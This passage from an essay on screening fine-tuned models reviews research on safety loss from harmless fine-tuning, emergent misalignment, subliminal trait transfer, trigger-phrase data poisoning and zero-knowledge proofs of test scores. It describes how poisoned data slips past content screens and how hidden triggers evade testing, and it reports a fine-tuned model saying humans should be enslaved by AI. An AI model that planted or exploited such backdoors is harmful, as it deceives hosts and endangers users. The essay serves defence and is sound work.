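Publishers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken that training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on common instruction datasets that contained nothing meant to cause harm (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023). They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 from each of 11 categories that Meta or OpenAI prohibits, and had GPT-4 rate the answers. Both models complied more often than before the fine-tuning, though less often than after training on harmful examples. Qi and colleagues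 suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that learning to be more helpful conflicts with learning to refuse.

A more recent experiment comes very close to the running example. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, trained LoRA adapters for one epoch on harmless data, using four chat models that included an 8-billion-parameter Llama. They measured how often each model refused harmful requests, averaged over seven sets of test prompts:

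| Training data | Llama, 8 billion | Llama, 3 billion | Gemma, 4 billion | Qwen, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 80.3% | 78.1% | 70.1% | 65.5% |
| Math | 77.5% | 72.5% | 70.1% | 60.9% |
| Code | 51.1% | 13.6% | 47.2% | 65.2% |
| General instructions | 40.4% | 33.9% | 43.7% | 34.4% |
| Medical | 56.5% | 62.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Legal | 51.9% | 42.2% | not tested | not tested |

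Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases. A host could have read every record in these datasets, approved them all with good reason, and still served an adapter that refused half as often as the base model.

The topic of the training data is a poor guide to how much safety a model loses. Training on code made one Llama model comply with most harmful requests but hardly changed Qwen. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The small effect of math is disputed. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost a substantial amount of safety after adapter training on GSM8K, the same collection of grade-school math problems.

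Fine-tuning can also make a model safer. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested models other people had published on Hugging Face. Seven fine-tunes of a small Llama model scored on average 3.1 points lower on safety than Meta's own chat version, but individual results ranged from 14.2 points lower to 6.2 points higher. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found that the medical models were not significantly safer overall. UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe.

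Han and Takahashi also tested the version of the small Llama model that Meta publishes without chat training. It scored 17.5 points lower than the chat version on safety and 34.5 points lower on resisting requests for help with cyberattacks. If a customer fine-tuned this version on screened data and uploaded the whole model, the starting model's digest would match the publisher's and the proof would be valid. So the host needs to screen the data and also keep a list of base models it considers safe enough to start from.

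Researchers don't agree on why harmless data has this effect. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism that steers the model's output toward a refusal. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other proposals, including that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, or that the damage depends on how similar the new data is to the safety-training data. Under any of these explanations, a screen would have to predict how the whole dataset will change a particular base model, which checking each record for violence or self-harm doesn't do.

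### Narrow training can cause broad misbehavior

Fine-tuning can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, and it can also make a model give harmful answers to ordinary questions. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's summary of the paper, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. When the researchers asked it for philosophical reflections, it answered that humans should be enslaved by artificial intelligence.

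Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, and it also occurs in open models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites experiments that produced it with a single rank-1 adapter, much smaller than the rank-16 adapter in the example.

The control experiments are the most worrying part for a host. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that training on secure code did not cause the broad misbehavior. In the earlier paper *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, but left the assistant's code nearly the same. The broad misbehavior did not appear in that case either.

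A screen for violent or hateful text would probably approve both datasets, and a scanner for security flaws would reject both. To tell them apart, the host would have to read each answer with its request and judge whether the assistant was quietly harming the user or doing what the user wanted. A capable language model could make that judgment for code, but the host would first have to know that this difference mattered.

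*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) proposes that the base model already contains a pattern of internal activity associated with a harmful character, and that the narrow training strengthens it. Blocking this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. The cause is still contested. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that differences in training setups make it hard to test one explanation against another.

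When the researchers spread a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects, the misbehavior increased. A host that screens datasets therefore can't make one safe just by limiting the questionable material on each subject. The host also has to test the finished model on subjects the training data didn't cover.

### Traits can pass through unrelated data

An expert could at least find the flaws in insecure code. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a case in which the training data appeared to contain nothing relevant at all, and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

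1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love cats, then generates continuations of random number sequences.
2. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favorite animal, and it says "cat" more often than it did before.

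The instruction given to the teacher slightly changes which numbers it picks. Learning to imitate those choices also shifts the student's preferences. A host would find no reason to reject such a file.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, and they saw no effect in Llama 3.1. Its strength also depended on the adapter's rank: it was strongest at rank 8 for cats and at rank 64 for eagles. This fragility is only partly reassuring, because many uploads a host receives are adapters.

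The effect also depended on the system prompt, text placed before the conversation that typically states what the model is. In one test, Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on number sequences from a teacher model that favored wolves, using a system prompt that identified the model as ChatGPT. With the same prompt, the trained model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers, compared with 0.9% with Qwen's usual prompt and 13.0% with no system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%. A host that tested the trained model only with Qwen's usual prompt would have missed the increase.

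Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained rank-8 adapters for five open models on data from teachers that preferred a certain color, animal or city. The data included numbers, chemical symbols, random tokens, solutions to math problems and Python code. In 678 of 900 comparisons, some other trait increased more in the student than the teacher's own trait did. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could make the student favor green. They measured changes in the probability of each answer, which can reveal shifts too small to affect what the model writes. This may be why they saw effects in a Llama 3.1 model.

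These experiments transferred harmless preferences, and Zhao and Zhong used teachers and students that started from the same model. But customers often generate training data with a copy of the model they are about to fine-tune. The dataset's digest doesn't identify the model that generated the examples, so a host should also ask which model it was and be wary of data from a model it would not serve.

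### A few hundred examples can be enough

The customers in these cases might all be honest, but Qi and colleagues also showed that someone can deliberately build a dataset that passes a content screen and still trains a model to carry out harmful requests.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a large, clean dataset barely dilutes the effect of whatever the screen missed. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in documents meant to teach the model to write gibberish after a certain trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

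The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. An 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model was trained to refuse harmful requests unless the request ended with a trigger. Whether this worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The example dataset, with 51,200 records, falls inside that range. If the host lets up to 0.5% of a dataset's records fail its screen, because screens make mistakes, it would accept this dataset with 256 bad records. The host should instead set its limit as a number of records, or remove every record that fails. In this experiment, the poisoned examples contained openly harmful answers, so a good screen should catch most of them.

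### What the record is worth after an incident

Supporters of provenance can accept all these results and still want the proof. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten openly harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Any reasonable screen would stop this dataset, but an uploader can skip the screen. Proof that the weights were trained on screened data closes this route, the cheapest and crudest way to make a harmful model, so anyone who still wants one has to work harder.

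The record may be even more useful after something goes wrong. If users report that a customer-service adapter gives dangerous medical advice, a host without a record can take down the adapter but can't learn much from it. With a record and the data, investigators can look for examples that might have caused the behavior, retrain the adapter without them, and see whether the behavior disappears. At the prices in the running example, each attempt costs $12 to $16. In their control experiments, Betley and colleagues similarly changed one feature of the data and trained again.

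As with signed manifests, the host can then search for the bad dataset's root and withdraw every model trained on it. This finds only exact copies of the dataset, because mixing the bad records with others changes the root. To find the records in other datasets, the host should store a digest of every record it screens, which takes about 1.6 megabytes for 51,200 records. It has to compute these digests without the random strings that uploaders add for privacy, or identical records won't match. To find reworded records, the host needs the text itself, because their digests will differ.

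The search also has to cover models derived from the bad one. A merged model may include the adapter's weights, and another customer may have used the adapter to generate training data. Because of subliminal learning, the host has reason to check models trained on that data even if the text looks harmless.

The data can also help with repairs. Seth and colleagues tried several methods on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on legal text, which had a refusal rate of 51.9%. A quick patch, calculated from the weights of two reference models, raised the rate to 72.8%. Repeating the fine-tuning with an added safeguard raised it to 93.6%, but this requires the original training data. The patch did slightly better than this second method on the math model. The original model's refusal rate was only 80.3%, so some of these gains could come from the model refusing too much in general.

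### Refusing safe models for lack of a record

A host that insists on a record will also turn away models that would have done no harm. Han and Takahashi's survey of Hugging Face gives an idea of how many models could be turned away. They collected 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters of four small base models and kept the 1,298 whose description pages mentioned fine-tuning or safety terms. They then used a language model to classify these pages, and it labeled 362 of them, or 13% of the original collection, as documenting the training dataset. For fine-tunes and adapters of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the count was 815 out of 3,353, or 24%.

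The true shares may be somewhat higher, because the language model didn't read the pages that the keyword filter removed. But naming a dataset is much easier than proving that the weights came from it. A strict rule would exclude most of these models, however they behave.

Two of the models that Han and Takahashi tested show how little documentation reveals by itself. The page for ReAligned, a fine-tune of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, names no dataset. Its average score for safety, cyber misuse, needless refusals and general ability was 0.3 points higher than the official model's. Another developer trained a Llama model on a dataset openly labeled as harmful and named that dataset on the model's page. That model's average was 17.5 points lower than the official model's. Screening that dataset would have caught the Llama model, as provenance checks should, but a rule that requires records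 would also have rejected ReAligned.

### Proving behavior instead of training

If good data can lead to bad behavior and undocumented models can behave well, a host might prefer evidence about behavior. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, apply zero-knowledge proofs to this problem. Unlike a proof of the training steps, theirs covers only how the finished model scores on a test. In a host's terms, it would work like this:

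1. The host announces how it will calculate the score and which scores it will accept.
2. The uploader commits to the weights.
3. The host picks the test prompts and reveals them.
4. The uploader runs the committed model on the prompts, calculates the score and proves that the calculation is correct.
5. The host checks the proof and accepts the model if the score is in the announced range.

The order matters because an uploader who saw the prompts first could train the model to do well on them. If the uploader changed the weights after step 2, they would no longer match the commitment.

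The score can be almost anything the host can calculate from the model's predictions. It might measure how well the model predicts medical text, or compare its errors on two groups of people. A safety score could measure the probability the model gives to a refusal after each harmful prompt. This is a narrower test than reading the answers the model writes, since a model might give some probability to a standard refusal and still usually comply.

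Because the proof covers a single pass through the model, its cost doesn't depend on how long training took. Liang and colleagues report these times for a test of 512 tokens:

| | Models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | Model with 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Committing to the weights, once per model | 138 to 206 seconds | About half an hour |
| Generating the proof | 41 to 59 seconds | 131 seconds |
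| Checking the proof | Less than half a second | Less than half a second |

These figures cover only the model's main operations. Liang and colleagues timed each one separately, using made-up numbers in place of real weights, and added up the times. A complete proof for a real model could take longer. Also, the proof applies to a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, so someone has to check that the served model behaves like that copy.

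A thorough test would be slow even at the published speed. Han and Takahashi used 12,538 prompts. If each one needed its own 131-second proof, proving the results for a 13-billion-parameter model would take 19 days on one graphics processor.

A host doesn't need this proof for weights it already has, because it can run the model on any prompts, read the full answers and keep the prompts secret. It should still follow the proof's order of steps and fix the digest of the uploaded file before choosing the test. The cryptography would be useful to someone who can't see the weights, such as a regulator or a business that wants evidence about a model from its supplier. Liang and colleagues caution against reading a proof of one score as a broader guarantee about safety or provenance.

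### What a finite test can miss

Test results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. When Seth and colleagues tested the Llama model trained on medical data, it refused 79.5% of the requests in one standard set and 22.1% in another. They also fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But when they prompted it to break fair-lending rules, it never refused, and 96% of its answers justified decisions by traits such as sex or religion. The general test did not reveal this problem. The original model had also done badly on the fair-lending test, refusing 8% of the time.

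Testing more prompts helps find failures that are common enough to turn up by chance, just as replaying more steps helps a spot check. If 12,538 random prompts produce no failures, the host can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than about 1 in 4,200 prompts of the same kind. That estimate may not hold for the host's customers, who may send very different prompts.

This calculation fails if the model has a hidden trigger. Suppose it misbehaves only when the prompt contains a particular nine-digit number. There are a billion such numbers, so a test with a million different ones has a 0.1% chance of including the right one. But the person who planted the trigger knows the number and can put it in every prompt.

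Experiments confirm that triggers can stay hidden. In *Emergent Misalignment*, models trained to write insecure code only when a trigger was present were also misaligned only when it was present. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama model behaved normally without its trigger, and even with phrases that closely resembled it, so a host that tested a similar phrase would not have detected the problem. The model also scored about the same on standard ability tests as one trained without the poisoned examples.

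Provenance can make testing more effective. As Souly and colleagues point out, an attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first, and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the finished model. If the host has the complete data and a perfect proof, any trigger the adapter learned in fine-tuning must come from those 51,200 examples. In Souly and colleagues' attack, the trigger appeared in every poisoned example, so the host could search for odd recurring phrases and try each on the model. Without the data, the host would have to guess among an almost unlimited number of phrases.

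The search works less well if the trigger is a topic or a situation, because no single phrase would stand out. It also wouldn't have found the preference for wolves, since the training data contained only numbers.
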